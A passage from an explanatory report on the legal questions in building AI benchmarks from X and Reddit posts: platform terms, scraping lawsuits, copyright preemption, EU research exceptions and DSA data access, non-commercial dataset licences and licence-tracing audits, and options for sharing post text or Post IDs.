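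Agreement is less certain when a researcher has only an ordinary account. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) compares two rulings from October 2026. In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, a California federal court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in the terms for Grok. The customer had clicked "Sign up with email", and the notice about the terms was at the very bottom of the screen, where he had no reason to look. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a New York federal court enforced a clause sending disputes to Texas. The link to X's terms was near the button that created the account, and Chen had later clicked "Got it" on a pop-up about new terms. Goldman doubts that "Got it" means "I accept", and notes that Chen had no lawyer to argue this.

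The platform's case is weaker still if the researcher never logged in. In January 2024 Meta lost a contract claim against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites and sells the data. Rub explains in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* that the court did not regard logged-out scraping of Facebook and Instagram as "use" of those services, so Meta's terms did not cover it. Rub adds that a platform can redraft its terms to cover logged-out scraping. The platform would still have to show that a visitor who clicked nothing had accepted them.

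The team in the invented case can argue that it made no contract with Reddit if it reads the advice forum while logged out, but not if it fetches comments through the API, as Cheng and colleagues did for their study of sycophancy.

X tries to bind later users of a benchmark by requiring developers to get those users' agreement to its terms before passing on any content. A developer who fails to do this is in breach, but a stranger who downloads the file has not agreed to anything, though they may still infringe copyright.

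### Is testing a model the same as training it?

On the ordinary meaning of the words, X's ban on using posts to "fine-tune or train" a model does not cover a benchmark that people use only for testing. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, whereas scoring a chatbot on X posts records its answers without changing those parameters.

But many benchmarks are used for more than testing. TweetEval includes training posts so that teams can adapt a model to each task before they test it. Using X posts this way appears to breach the current terms if the model is a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks. Barbieri and colleagues' further training of a language model on 60 million tweets would also be difficult to defend under those terms. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score is also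 close to training on the test, particularly if software uses the scores to update the model's parameters.

X's documents differ on how far the ban extends. The Developer Agreement and the page on restricted uses mention only foundation and frontier models, and the agreement defines neither term. The developer guidelines prohibit using X data "to train ML models", which would include a small irony classifier. The guidelines are not among the policies that the agreement lists as part of the contract. The narrower wording should therefore prevail in court, but X can suspend a researcher's access without going to court.

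A team that wants to comply with the narrower ban can release only test items, prohibit training on them in its own terms of release, and check that any commercial model it uses is not trained on customers' inputs. It can't fully prevent training by others, because once the posts are on a public website, an AI company's crawler may collect them for a training corpus.

The distinction between testing and training helps much less on Reddit, because its policy requires approval for mining and sharing data as well as for training on it. The advice benchmark involves both mining and sharing, even if nobody trains a model on it.

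### Does labelling a post's politics break the rule on inference?

One task in TweetEval is to detect an author's stance on a topic such as abortion. X forbids developers from inferring "political affiliation or beliefs", but the rule concerns information about X users. A benchmark builder can argue that the label "opposes the proposal" describes the post rather than its writer. People quote opponents, make jokes and repeat slogans, so a post's stance isn't necessarily the writer's own.

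This argument weakens when the label can be traced to an account. A table with a username in one column and "opposes abortion" in the next records a user's political belief, even if its makers describe it differently. Combining 200 posts from one account to predict how its owner votes is a clear breach.

X's guidelines make an exception for aggregate analysis, provided that it stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs, and that the data is not "linkable". A chart of how many posts support each side would qualify, but a benchmark probably would not, because it has to store a label for each post.

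The rule also conflicts with X's preference for sharing Post IDs instead of text. A Post ID identifies the post and its author, so a file of Post IDs and political labels links each label to an author. Publishing only the text would make the labels harder to trace, though a search for the exact words might still find the author. But it would also break X's restrictions on redistribution. A team that wants to release stance labels for X posts should therefore describe the labels in its application and get X's written approval.

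The advice benchmark's labels are less of a problem, because they record which advice is best, not a fact about the person who asked. Labelling each writer's depression or sexuality would create a problem, as would sorting the accounts by such traits to study whether chatbots treat some groups differently. Reddit's policy has no explicit exception for aggregate research.

### Does copyright law displace the claim?

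In the United States, contract law is mainly state law, and federal copyright law can override (preempt) a state-law claim. Fair use can therefore matter indirectly, if a court decides that copyright law prevents the platform from enforcing the contract.

There are two ways to argue that federal copyright law overrides a platform's terms. The first relies on section 301 of the Copyright Act, which overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright in works of the kind copyright covers. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. Courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough. Rub notes that many courts think it is, but the federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that a contract claim can be equivalent to a copyright claim. The second is conflict preemption, which applies if enforcing the contract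 would undermine the policy of copyright law.

In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's claims against Bright Data on the ground of conflict preemption. According to Rub, he gave three reasons. First, X does not own its users' posts, yet its terms interfere with the users' freedom to let others copy those posts. Second, the terms ban scraping even when the copying would be fair use. Third, X was willing to sell the same data, so its main interest was in being paid for copying, which copyright law already regulates. A platform could not avoid this last objection by rewriting its terms.

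If other courts followed Alsup, most bans on scraping public posts would be difficult to enforce. But his ruling does not bind other judges, and X's Developer Agreement sends disputes with most developers outside Europe to courts in Texas, where a judge may disagree. According to Rub, platforms can also argue that their terms protect something other than payment, such as users' privacy. Rub adds that a negotiated contract should be harder to override than a standard form. A researcher who negotiates individual conditions with a platform may therefore have a weaker preemption argument than one who scraped the site.

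Reddit has emphasised privacy in its case against Anthropic. It sued in a California state court in June 2025, accusing Anthropic of scraping the site to train Claude and claiming breach of contract and four other state-law wrongs. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's complaint was really about copying. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in an order entered on 30 March 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), she found that every claim included an element beyond copying. The contract claim concerned limits on access and commercial use, and another claim concerned Reddit's privacy promises to its users.

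The order decides only where the case is heard. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that a federal judge must return a case to state court if there is any doubt about federal jurisdiction. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, but she relied on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain". The order still matters to researchers because it shows how a platform can frame a dispute about copied posts as one about access and privacy.

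These arguments are particularly strong for an advice forum, where people disclose illnesses and family conflicts and may later delete their posts. A university that publishes those posts can't assume a judge would see Reddit's objection as merely a demand for payment.

### What damage can the platform claim?

A university that copies 5,000 posts takes no noticeable revenue from a platform and puts almost no load on its servers. Companies that scrape at large scale are in a different position. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times, and is suing the company for interference with its servers as well as breach of contract.

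X has had trouble proving damage in its lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had scraped posts to study hate speech. According to the Knight Institute (2024), a federal court dismissed the case because the only losses X could identify came from the group's published criticism, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at a hearing in September 2026, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

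In November 2024, X added a liquidated damages clause, which fixes the damages for a breach in advance, so that it would not have to prove its losses. The clause sets damages of $15,000 for accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours in violation of the terms. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a summary of the terms effective from 9 October 2026, indicates that the rate is still $15,000 per million posts. The advice benchmark's 5,000 posts would be far below the threshold, but someone who scraped 60 million posts in a day could face a claim for $900,000. A court could still refuse to enforce the clause if it considered the sum a penalty instead of a reasonable estimate of X's loss.

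A platform does not have to prove any loss to close accounts, cancel API keys or demand that researchers delete their data. A team halfway through a project is usually more likely to lose access than to pay damages.

### Claims that do not need a contract

A researcher who never accepted a platform's terms may still face a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 of this US law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and supplying tools for that purpose.

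Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search company, under the DMCA. They allegedly took extracts of Reddit posts from Google's search results, not from Reddit itself. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, which tries to block bots with CAPTCHAs and other tests. Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors.

On 31 July 2026, New York federal judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he reasoned that SearchGuard could count as an access control even though people can read the same results freely, just as a door with facial recognition can open for residents and stay shut for other visitors. He also rejected the argument that short extracts can never have copyright protection. He dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and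 unfair competition because copyright law displaced them. Thompson had reached the opposite result on unjust enrichment in the Anthropic case, though on different allegations.

Engelmayer also accepted, for this stage of the case, that scraping that defeats Reddit's deletion feature could harm the company's reputation, because the feature helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction, trauma and relationships. The advice benchmark would consist of posts about these subjects.

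Google sued SerpApi over the same system, but a California federal judge dismissed its complaint in July 2026. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the people who owned copyright in the search results. Reddit had described its licence from users and its agreement with Google in more detail, so the two rulings do not necessarily conflict.

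For researchers, how they collect posts matters as much as how many they collect. Using rotating network addresses or fake browser details to get past a bot check can lead to a DMCA claim. But a New York court ruled that ignoring a site's robots.txt file when crawling is not circumvention under the DMCA, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025). Ignoring the file may still breach a contract, and builders in the EU who rely on the Article 4 copyright exception may lose its protection.

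None of these lawsuits has settled whether a university may build a non-commercial benchmark from public posts:

| Case | Main ruling | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| X v. Bright Data | May 2024: copyright law displaces X's scraping claims | In November 2024, Alsup let X bring narrower claims about strain on its servers |
| X v. CCDH | March 2024: court dismisses the case | Appeal judges heard the case in September 2026 |
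| Reddit v. Anthropic | March 2026: case returns to state court | No decision on the merits as of September 2026 |
| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | July 2026: most DMCA claims proceed | The case was continuing in November 2026, when Perplexity dropped its choice of law firm |
| Google v. SerpApi | July 2026: court dismisses the complaint | The judge left Google free to file again |

Even when a platform can't enforce its terms, researchers may still learn something from them about what users expect. But the terms are a poor substitute for ethical judgement, since they mix protections for users with protections for the company's income. *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, a study of scraping clauses, recommends that researchers consider the source of the data and the context of the research as well as the terms.

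### When European law overrides the terms

European researchers can rely on Article 7 of the EU copyright directive instead of preemption. Under Article 7, a contract term is unenforceable if it contradicts Article 3, the text and data mining exception for research organisations. If a Danish university has lawful access to X posts, X cannot enforce a clause that forbids the university from copying them for scientific mining. Irish law governs X's agreement with European developers, but Ireland has to apply Article 7 too.

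The override, which is restricted to Article 3, does not require X to provide an API key or keep an account open. Article 3 also lets copyright owners take only the measures necessary to protect the security of their networks, so a platform can still limit how fast a university's program requests pages.

Lawful access can also be hard to establish when only logged-in users can see the posts. The platform can argue that its terms define who has lawful access. If that argument always succeeded, platforms could use their terms to defeat the exception, which Article 7 is meant to prevent. A university with an ordinary, valid account can therefore reasonably argue that its access is lawful, though that argument may fail.

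A contract may bind researchers more tightly when the material has no legal protection. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU considered a price comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website. The court held that the user rights in the EU's database directive did not restrict Ryanair's contract terms if neither copyright nor the special database right protected the data. The same reasoning could apply to posts such as "Same here", where the copyright exception has nothing to exempt, but it matters little for long advice posts.

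Article 7 leaves restrictions on sharing in place, because Article 3 does not cover publication. The Danish university could disregard a contractual ban on mining but would still have to follow X's limits on redistribution. It is unclear whether Article 7 overrides X's ban on inferring sensitive traits. Finding patterns in text is the purpose of mining, but X can argue that the ban protects people's privacy and does not restrict copying.

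### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is publicly accessible on their sites, without undue delay and in real time where technically possible. Very large online platforms are services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

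Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure, but they do not have to work at a university. They may request only the data they need. The research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. A separate procedure, under Article 40(4), lets vetted researchers request data that is not public.

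This purpose excludes many benchmarks. A team studying how illegal hate speech spreads on X in Europe could qualify, and might need a labelled test set to evaluate its detection software. A team that wants 50,000 jokes to compare language models on irony probably could not qualify. The advice benchmark is also a poor fit, because it measures chatbots' judgement, not the risks that Reddit creates. Article 40(12) applies to Reddit only if the Commission designates it, and the Commission's first designations, in April 2023, did not include Reddit.

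Even researchers whose applications succeed may be unable to release the data they collect. X's agreement limits data obtained under Article 40 to research on systemic risks in the EU. It also bars researchers from passing the data, or anything derived from it, to people outside their approved application, except where the DSA's vetting procedure or another law provides for it. Article 40(12) grants access but does not expressly grant a right to republish posts. Dataset builders are therefore most likely to use this access to develop and test methods privately, rather than to assemble a public benchmark.

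On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its first fine under the Act. One breach was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission objected to terms that prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, including by scraping, and to unnecessary barriers in X's application process. The other two breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements, so the fine was not only for restricting research.

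Meta and TikTok have faced complaints similar to those against X. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both companies had made it too burdensome to request public data, which often left researchers with partial or unreliable datasets. This is a formal accusation that the companies can answer, not a finding of guilt.

The fine gives researchers who qualify under Article 40(12) a strong argument if X invokes its scraping ban against them. The ban still applies to everyone else, and researchers can't use the DSA to justify collecting posts for an ordinary language benchmark.

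## What a non-commercial licence on a dataset covers

Many dataset builders release their benchmarks under a non-commercial licence, often because they don't want companies to profit from other people's posts. But the licence covers only the parts of the benchmark that the builder owns, and it restricts only uses that need the builder's permission.

### How Creative Commons defines non-commercial

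The best-known non-commercial licences come from Creative Commons, an American non-profit that writes standard copyright licences for anyone to use. All six of its licences require users to credit the source (attribution, or BY). Three also allow only non-commercial (NC) use, which Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* defines as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

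A non-commercial (NC) licence limits what a dataset is used for, regardless of who uses it. A chatbot company may use an NC dataset in a study whose main purpose is scientific. A university that builds the same data into a product it sells breaks the licence condition, even if the university is a charity.

The definition of non-commercial use depends on purpose, so people can disagree about which uses qualify. In a survey for Creative Commons, 87% of creators and 85% of users found an earlier, nearly identical definition the same as their own or compatible with it, but only 43% of creators and 42% of users called it essentially the same. Creative Commons says there appear to be few actual disputes over the term.

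A dataset's builder cannot change what its licence permits by stating the intended use elsewhere. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, a dataset of image URLs and captions. Its curators intend it for academic research and do not condone its use to train deployed models. But they released it under CC BY, which permits commercial use, and some people who reported problems with the dataset said they had downloaded it for a company.

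### Share-alike, no-derivatives and "research only"

Share-alike (SA) terms allow commercial use, but anyone who publishes an adapted version must put it under the same or a compatible licence. People sometimes confuse share-alike terms with non-commercial ones. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) sorts datasets by licence and puts ToLD-BR, a collection of Brazilian tweets, in its non-commercial group, which is more cautious than the data's CC BY-SA licence requires.

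No-derivatives (ND) terms let people share the original but not an adapted version. They suit a benchmark badly because another team could not publish a translation or corrected labels. They can also conflict with the builder's own intended uses for the dataset. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines a Kurdish speech dataset under CC BY-NC-ND whose documentation lists training speech models as an intended use. Releasing a model trained on the recordings arguably means distributing an adaptation, which the licence forbids.

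"Research only" terms are usually custom conditions, and they can be narrower than NC. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, allows only non-commercial research and education. *LAION-C* (2025), an image benchmark built from ImageNet, uses CC BY-NC to comply with those terms. But CC BY-NC allows some uses that ImageNet's terms don't, such as an artist showing the pictures in a free exhibition unrelated to research or education.

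Some licences depend on who the user is. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents a licence for African language data that leaves research unrestricted and lets African companies use the data commercially, while companies from elsewhere pay a fee. The money must go towards collecting more data in the same language. A company in Lagos and a company in London could therefore use the dataset in the same way on different terms, whereas an NC licence would treat them alike.

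### What a dataset builder can license

A dataset builder can license the labels, the documentation, the code and any rights it holds in the selection and arrangement of the items, but not the posts, which belong to the people who wrote them. Creative Commons tells database providers to get permission from the owners of the contents or to mark clearly which material the licence does not cover. But Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, observed that most developers seem to assume they alone own their datasets.

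Even the builder's own contribution may have little protection. Copyright normally protects a paragraph of advice written by an annotator, but it doesn't protect a one-word verdict such as "wrong". The EU's separate database right protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, but not in creating it, so it may not cover labels the builder created. If the builder has no rights in a label, an NC licence doesn't stop anyone from copying it.

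Code usually needs a different licence from data. The MIT licence, a common choice for code, allows any use, including commercial use, as long as anyone who passes the code on keeps the copyright notice and the licence text. Dataset builders often write "MIT" on a dataset's web page without including the notice or the text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with MIT or two similar licences lacked the full licence text. A team can avoid this problem by putting a licence file in each folder and stating which files it covers.

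### A benchmark with four layers

Suppose the team in the invented case writes a paragraph of recommended advice for each of its 5,000 posts, and releases these labels under CC BY-NC and its scoring code under the MIT licence. For 1,000 of the posts, it also includes ratings of how serious the quarrel is, taken from an earlier dataset licensed under CC BY-NC-SA.

| Layer | Terms | Non-commercial user | Commercial user |
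|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | No licence from the team | Needs the author's permission or a copyright exception | The same, though fewer exceptions may apply |
| Labels | CC BY-NC | May copy, adapt and share them with credit | Needs the team's permission or an exception |
| Code | MIT | May use it freely, keeping the notice and licence text | The same |
| Ratings | CC BY-NC-SA | May copy and share them with credit; adaptations must carry the same licence | Needs permission from the earlier dataset's makers or an exception |

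A university testing a chatbot for a research paper can use the labels, ratings and code under their licences. It needs its own legal basis, such as a research exception or fair use, to use the posts. A company that wants to improve its product can rely on a licence only for the code.

The company could ask the team for a commercial licence to the labels, because Creative Commons licences are non-exclusive and the team can also offer the labels on other terms. It could not get commercial rights to the whole benchmark this way. Under the legal text, which the licence catalogue SPDX reproduces in *Creative Commons Attribution Non Commercial Share Alike 4.0 International*, each later recipient gets permission directly from the original licensor, so the team cannot waive the NC condition on the ratings or sell permission to use the posts.

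The ratings can also affect how the team licenses its own work. If it rewrites its labels to incorporate protected parts of the earlier dataset, it has to publish the result under CC BY-NC-SA. If the team holds an EU database right in its benchmark and includes a substantial part of the earlier database, its own database also counts as an adaptation, and the share-alike condition applies to it. This does not make the individual labels share-alike, so the team could still offer them separately under CC BY-NC.

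It would be simpler for the team to leave the ratings out and publish a script that downloads them from their original source. The safety classification project that sorted datasets by licence rebuilds its corpus with such scripts and keeps non-commercial data in a separate file, so users can leave that data out without tracing the source of each row.

### Does the licence protect the people who wrote the posts?

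A builder might ban commercial use to protect the people who wrote the posts, reasoning that companies are the most likely to exploit their stories. The ban protects them only if the builder holds the relevant rights, the company's use needs a licence, and the condition stays with the data as others copy it. The builder can't assume any of these.

The team building the dataset does not hold the rights in the posts. Without any licence, a company already has no permission to copy the posts, so a non-commercial (NC) licence on the labels removes no permission it had. Putting CC BY-NC on the whole file, posts included, is worse than doing nothing, because the team would be telling every non-commercial user that they may republish 5,000 personal stories. The people who wrote those stories never agreed to this, and the team has no power to allow it.

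Even for the labels, the company may not need a licence. Creative Commons licences do not restrict anything that a copyright exception allows. A company in the EU may be able to rely on Article 4, and an American company may have a fair use defence. Creative Commons therefore advises that choosing a stricter licence to prevent AI training "is not an effective approach". Its *CC License Guidance*, published in September 2026, adds that a stricter licence may limit what people can do with a work without stopping AI companies from using it.

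The non-commercial condition still legally applies when someone downloads the labels from a copy that no longer mentions it. But people can't follow a condition they don't know about, and audits of dataset licences show that this information often gets lost.

### What the licence audits found

Longpre and colleagues audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used to fine-tune language models. Annotators gathered licence statements from hosting sites, code repositories and papers. They counted only licences that a dataset's makers had applied to the data, not to its code, and recorded the strictest conditions when a dataset had several licences.

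An audit of dataset licences found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets it covered. Annotators traced each dataset to its source, which reduced the share without a known licence to 30%. They also found that 66% of Hugging Face's licence labels put the dataset in a different category of use from the makers' own terms, often a more permissive one. The audit left out datasets related to common benchmarks, so it is better evidence about training data than about test sets.

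In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets through models to software. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face up to April 2025. They linked models to the training datasets that the models' makers had declared, then searched GitHub for software that used the more popular models. They then compared the licence categories of the linked items.

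Retention here is the share of links on which the licence category stays the same. For non-commercial licences, it was 20.7% from dataset to model and 6.7% from model to application. The 6.7% is based on models that had a non-commercial licence, so it is not the share of non-commercial dataset licences that were kept through both steps.

Plain non-commercial licences made up only 2.3% of the categorised model licences in the audit and 0.9% of the repository licences. Developers who started with non-commercial material were therefore much more likely than others to choose a non-commercial licence themselves, so low retention does not mean that they ignored these licences entirely.

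A change of licence is not always a breach. An application's MIT licence may cover only the developer's own code, while the model it downloads stays under separate terms. The developer may have bought permission or relied on an exception, or the original label may have been wrong. Jewitt and colleagues also put NC and NC-SA in separate categories, so they count a change from one to the other as a loss even though both ban commercial use. A developer who keeps the NC label can still breach the condition by selling the model.

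The researchers checked whether the dataset and model licences were compatible on each of 79,667 links between datasets and models, and found conflicts on 13,921 of them (17.5%). In 2,620 of these conflicts, a model trained on non-commercial data had a permissive licence, meaning one with few conditions. The total depends heavily on the rules used for judging compatibility. On the same type of link, rules from an earlier study gave a conflict rate of only 1.4%, and the European Commission's licensing tool gave 12.1%.

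*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. This time the researchers grouped all non-commercial and no-derivatives licences together, so a switch between them did not count as a loss. Fewer than 7% of the chains that began with one of these licences still had one at the end, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences.

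That contrast exaggerates how carefully developers follow permissive licences. In the 2025 audit, 90.6% of repository licences were permissive, so most applications would match a permissive dataset by chance. The low figure for restrictive licences is more informative, and individual cases support it. For example, none of the 89 models downstream of Wukong100m, a dataset whose licence bans commercial use and derivatives, kept those restrictions. But the sample covers only popular models whose makers disclosed their training data, and such disclosure exists for just 7.1% of Hugging Face models. Nobody knows whether the makers of other models follow licences more or less carefully.

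Some companies respect non-commercial terms. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) examines NV-Embed-v2, a text search model that NVIDIA released under CC BY-NC. An NVIDIA representative explained publicly that the company could not offer the model commercially because it had trained it on non-commercial data. NVIDIA directs paying customers to a separate product. An NC licence can therefore deter commercial use, but it is weak protection if a company doesn't check its sources.

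### A company advertises its score

Suppose a company runs its chatbot on the advice benchmark and then advertises that the chatbot came first. The score is a fact, and stating a fact doesn't require a copyright licence. Creative Commons' *Content mining* explains that an analysis based on findings from licensed material is not an adaptation of that material. Any breach of the licence would have happened when the company copied the labels to run the test.

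Running the test in private does not exempt the company. Under version 4.0 of the licences, the NC condition applies to any copying that needs permission, even if the user shares nothing. A test run to decide whether a product is ready for sale, or mainly to promote it, is clearly directed towards commercial advantage. The company would need a copyright exception or a separate licence from the team.

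The answer changes if a university runs the test for a research paper and the company only quotes the result, because the university's purpose was non-commercial and the company copied no labels. A company laboratory that tests its own chatbot for a scientific paper falls between these cases. If the marketing department later quotes the paper, that does not necessarily change the purpose of the original test, but it would weaken the company's claim to a non-commercial purpose if the company had planned the campaign before the test.

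The hypothetical team wants chatbot companies to use its benchmark, so CC BY-NC is a poor choice for its labels. It could use CC BY instead, or keep CC BY-NC and add written permission for anyone to run the benchmark and publish the score for any purpose. That permission would still cover only the team's own work, not the posts or the ratings from the earlier dataset.

### A model trained on the data is released for any use

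On a cautious reading, a university breaks the NC condition if it trains a model on the labels and releases the model under a licence that allows commercial use. Creative Commons advises people who want to follow the condition to keep every stage non-commercial, from copying the training data to sharing the finished model. It acknowledges that this may go further than the law requires.

The legal answer depends mainly on whether the model contains protected parts of the labels. If it can reproduce whole paragraphs of the team's advice, the university may be distributing a copy or an adaptation. If the model has learned only general patterns, the university may not be sharing any licensed material, in which case the NC condition would not apply to sharing the model. The original copying would still need to be non-commercial or fall under an exception.

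Developers have avoided the question of whether a language model is an adaptation of its training text. The Dutch project behind *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) assumes that it could be, so the project excludes NC, SA and ND material. The developer of a medical research tool, described in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), considered the question unsettled, so he released a version fine-tuned only on permissively licensed articles and kept the version fine-tuned on all the articles private.

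### A non-profit collects what a company later uses

Critics call it "data laundering" when a university or non-profit collects protected material under rules that favour research and a company then profits from it. Their main example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The non-profit LAION compiled a dataset, and researchers at a Munich university trained the model on part of it. The company Stability AI donated the computing power and later built a business around the model. Artists who sued Stability AI alleged that its chief executive had also funded the dataset.

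Critics worry that the artists may have nobody to hold responsible, because the non-profit can say it did research and the company can say it did not collect the data. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 in 2024 thought it was unclear whether later commercial use would defeat a fair use defence for either the company or the institution that made the dataset.

One reply is that open datasets limit the power of large companies, which can afford to collect data privately. In a 2023 Bloomberg article that Gulf News republished, LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann said he had feared "really bad effects for society" if one, two or three companies controlled the technology. A dataset that only universities could use would not help small companies compete with large ones.

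The best legal reply to the charge of data laundering is that a research exception does not pass from one user to the next. A company that downloads a dataset makes its own copies and must justify them itself. The Hamburg courts accepted LAION's research defence even though companies could use its dataset, but they did not excuse anything those companies did. On this view, a company that uses a non-profit's dataset is in the same legal position as if it had collected the material itself.

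This reply works well for datasets but less well for models. If a university trains the model and gives it to the company, the company may never copy the training data, so a court may have no new copying to judge. Article 3's limits on company influence address part of the problem, but they may not cover a company that only donates computing power.

### Openly licensed alternatives

Builders can avoid many of these problems by choosing text that its owners have licensed for broad reuse. The GPT-NL corpus accepts public-domain text and text under CC BY or under CC0, which waives copyright. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection released in 2025 for training language models, also accepts share-alike licences and includes posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

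Openly licensed material is scarce and unrepresentative. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01% of the images in LAION's five-billion-image dataset were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Keeping only images with suitable licences also introduced severe bias. Ordinary Reddit posts have no public licence, so the same filter would leave the advice benchmark almost empty.

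Stack Exchange is a more realistic source, because its users license their posts under CC BY-SA. The team could build a similar test from its site on interpersonal problems, since the licence lets anyone copy and publish the posts with credit. The questions would be tidier than those on Reddit, and the people asking them might be different. Creative Commons does not allow the team to remix these posts with BY-NC material. The team must release its labels under CC BY-SA if they adapt the posts. If the labels are separate works, the team can use another licence for them but should keep them in their own file.

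Creative Commons recommends against NC and ND licences for scholarly databases. Its guide to sharing scientific data offers only CC0 and CC BY. The education researcher Stephen Downes questions this choice because both licences let corporations train AI models on the data. His objection is stronger for datasets whose makers own the contents, such as recordings by volunteers. For the advice benchmark, the people who wrote the posts have the most reason to object to commercial use, and the licence the team chooses for its labels does not control how those posts are used.

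## Sharing the text, the Post IDs or neither

A licence on the labels does not settle how the posts themselves are shared. A dataset builder can release the text, the Post IDs needed to look it up, or only results derived from it. Publishing the text makes a benchmark easy to reuse but exposes the builder to complaints from platforms and the people who wrote the posts. Withholding it avoids most complaints but may leave other teams unable to repeat the test.

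### Five forms of release

The simplest option is to publish the full text on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, which gives every user identical items. But the European text and data mining exceptions do not cover publishing other people's writing, and the builder cannot remove a post from copies that people have already downloaded.

A builder can instead publish Post IDs, each paired with a label such as "ironic". Users then fetch the text from the platform themselves.

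Under gated access, people apply, identify themselves and accept conditions before they receive the text. *The End of the Rehydration Era*, by Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues, reviews 45 Twitter datasets on abusive language and automated accounts, and recommends conditions that forbid recipients to share the data or contact the people in it. Gated access also depends on someone answering the requests. The team contacted 14 creators of abusive-language datasets, and 11 replied within days and supplied the data.

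In a hosted test, the text stays on the builder's server. Other teams submit a system, and the builder runs it and returns a score. Many competitions use a weaker version, in which teams receive the posts and only the labels stay hidden.

The last option is to release only derived data, such as word counts, summary statistics or numerical features computed from the text. Other researchers can use this to check a paper's figures, but they can't test a new language system on it. Very detailed features may also reveal much of the original wording.

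| Form | Legal exposure from sharing | Respect for deletion | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in public | Highest | Poor: old downloads keep deleted posts | Best: everyone has the same items |
| Post IDs with labels | Lower, but each label points to a traceable post | Good if users fetch the posts from the platform | Poor, and usually worse over time |
| Gated access | Medium: fewer recipients, who accept conditions | Fair: the builder knows whom to notify | Good while someone handles requests |
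| Hosted test | Low | Good: the builder can correct a single copy | Good while the server runs |
| Derived data only | Lowest | Good if no row leads back to a post | Limited to checking published figures |

### What X allows

X would like builders to share Post IDs. Its page on restricted uses sets these limits for data from its API:

- **Post IDs:** up to 1.5 million to one recipient in any 30 days, unless X gives written permission for more.
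- **Post IDs for academic research:** no cap, if the person shares them on behalf of an academic institution and solely for non-commercial research.
- **Full posts:** up to 50,000 per recipient per day, by non-automated means such as a spreadsheet, and never in public. X gives a public GitHub repository as an example of what it does not allow.

X's *Developer Policy*, which is part of the contract, is stricter on two points. It allows only 500 full posts per person per day, and it restricts academic sharing of Post IDs to non-commercial research that X has approved in writing, or to peer review and validation of that research. The policy also requires developers to follow the restricted-use rules, so neither document clearly overrides the other. A builder should plan for the stricter limits or ask X for a written answer.

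If the 5,000 posts in the invented benchmark came from X, an applicant could receive them all in one day under the higher limit but would need ten days under the lower one. A benchmark the size of TweetEval, with about 200,000 posts, would take four days under the higher limit and 400 days under the lower one.

X also requires developers to keep stored posts up to date. If an author deletes a post or makes it private, or if X suspends the account, the developer must delete or change the stored copy as soon as reasonably possible. If X or the account owner requests the change, the developer has 24 hours. In its developer guidelines, X applies the 24-hour limit to every post that it suspends or removes, even without a request. Developers who lose API access have ten business days to delete all their X data, including any full-text benchmark built from it. It is less certain that X could enforce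 these terms in court, for the reasons that apply to platform terms generally.

### How the limits hardened

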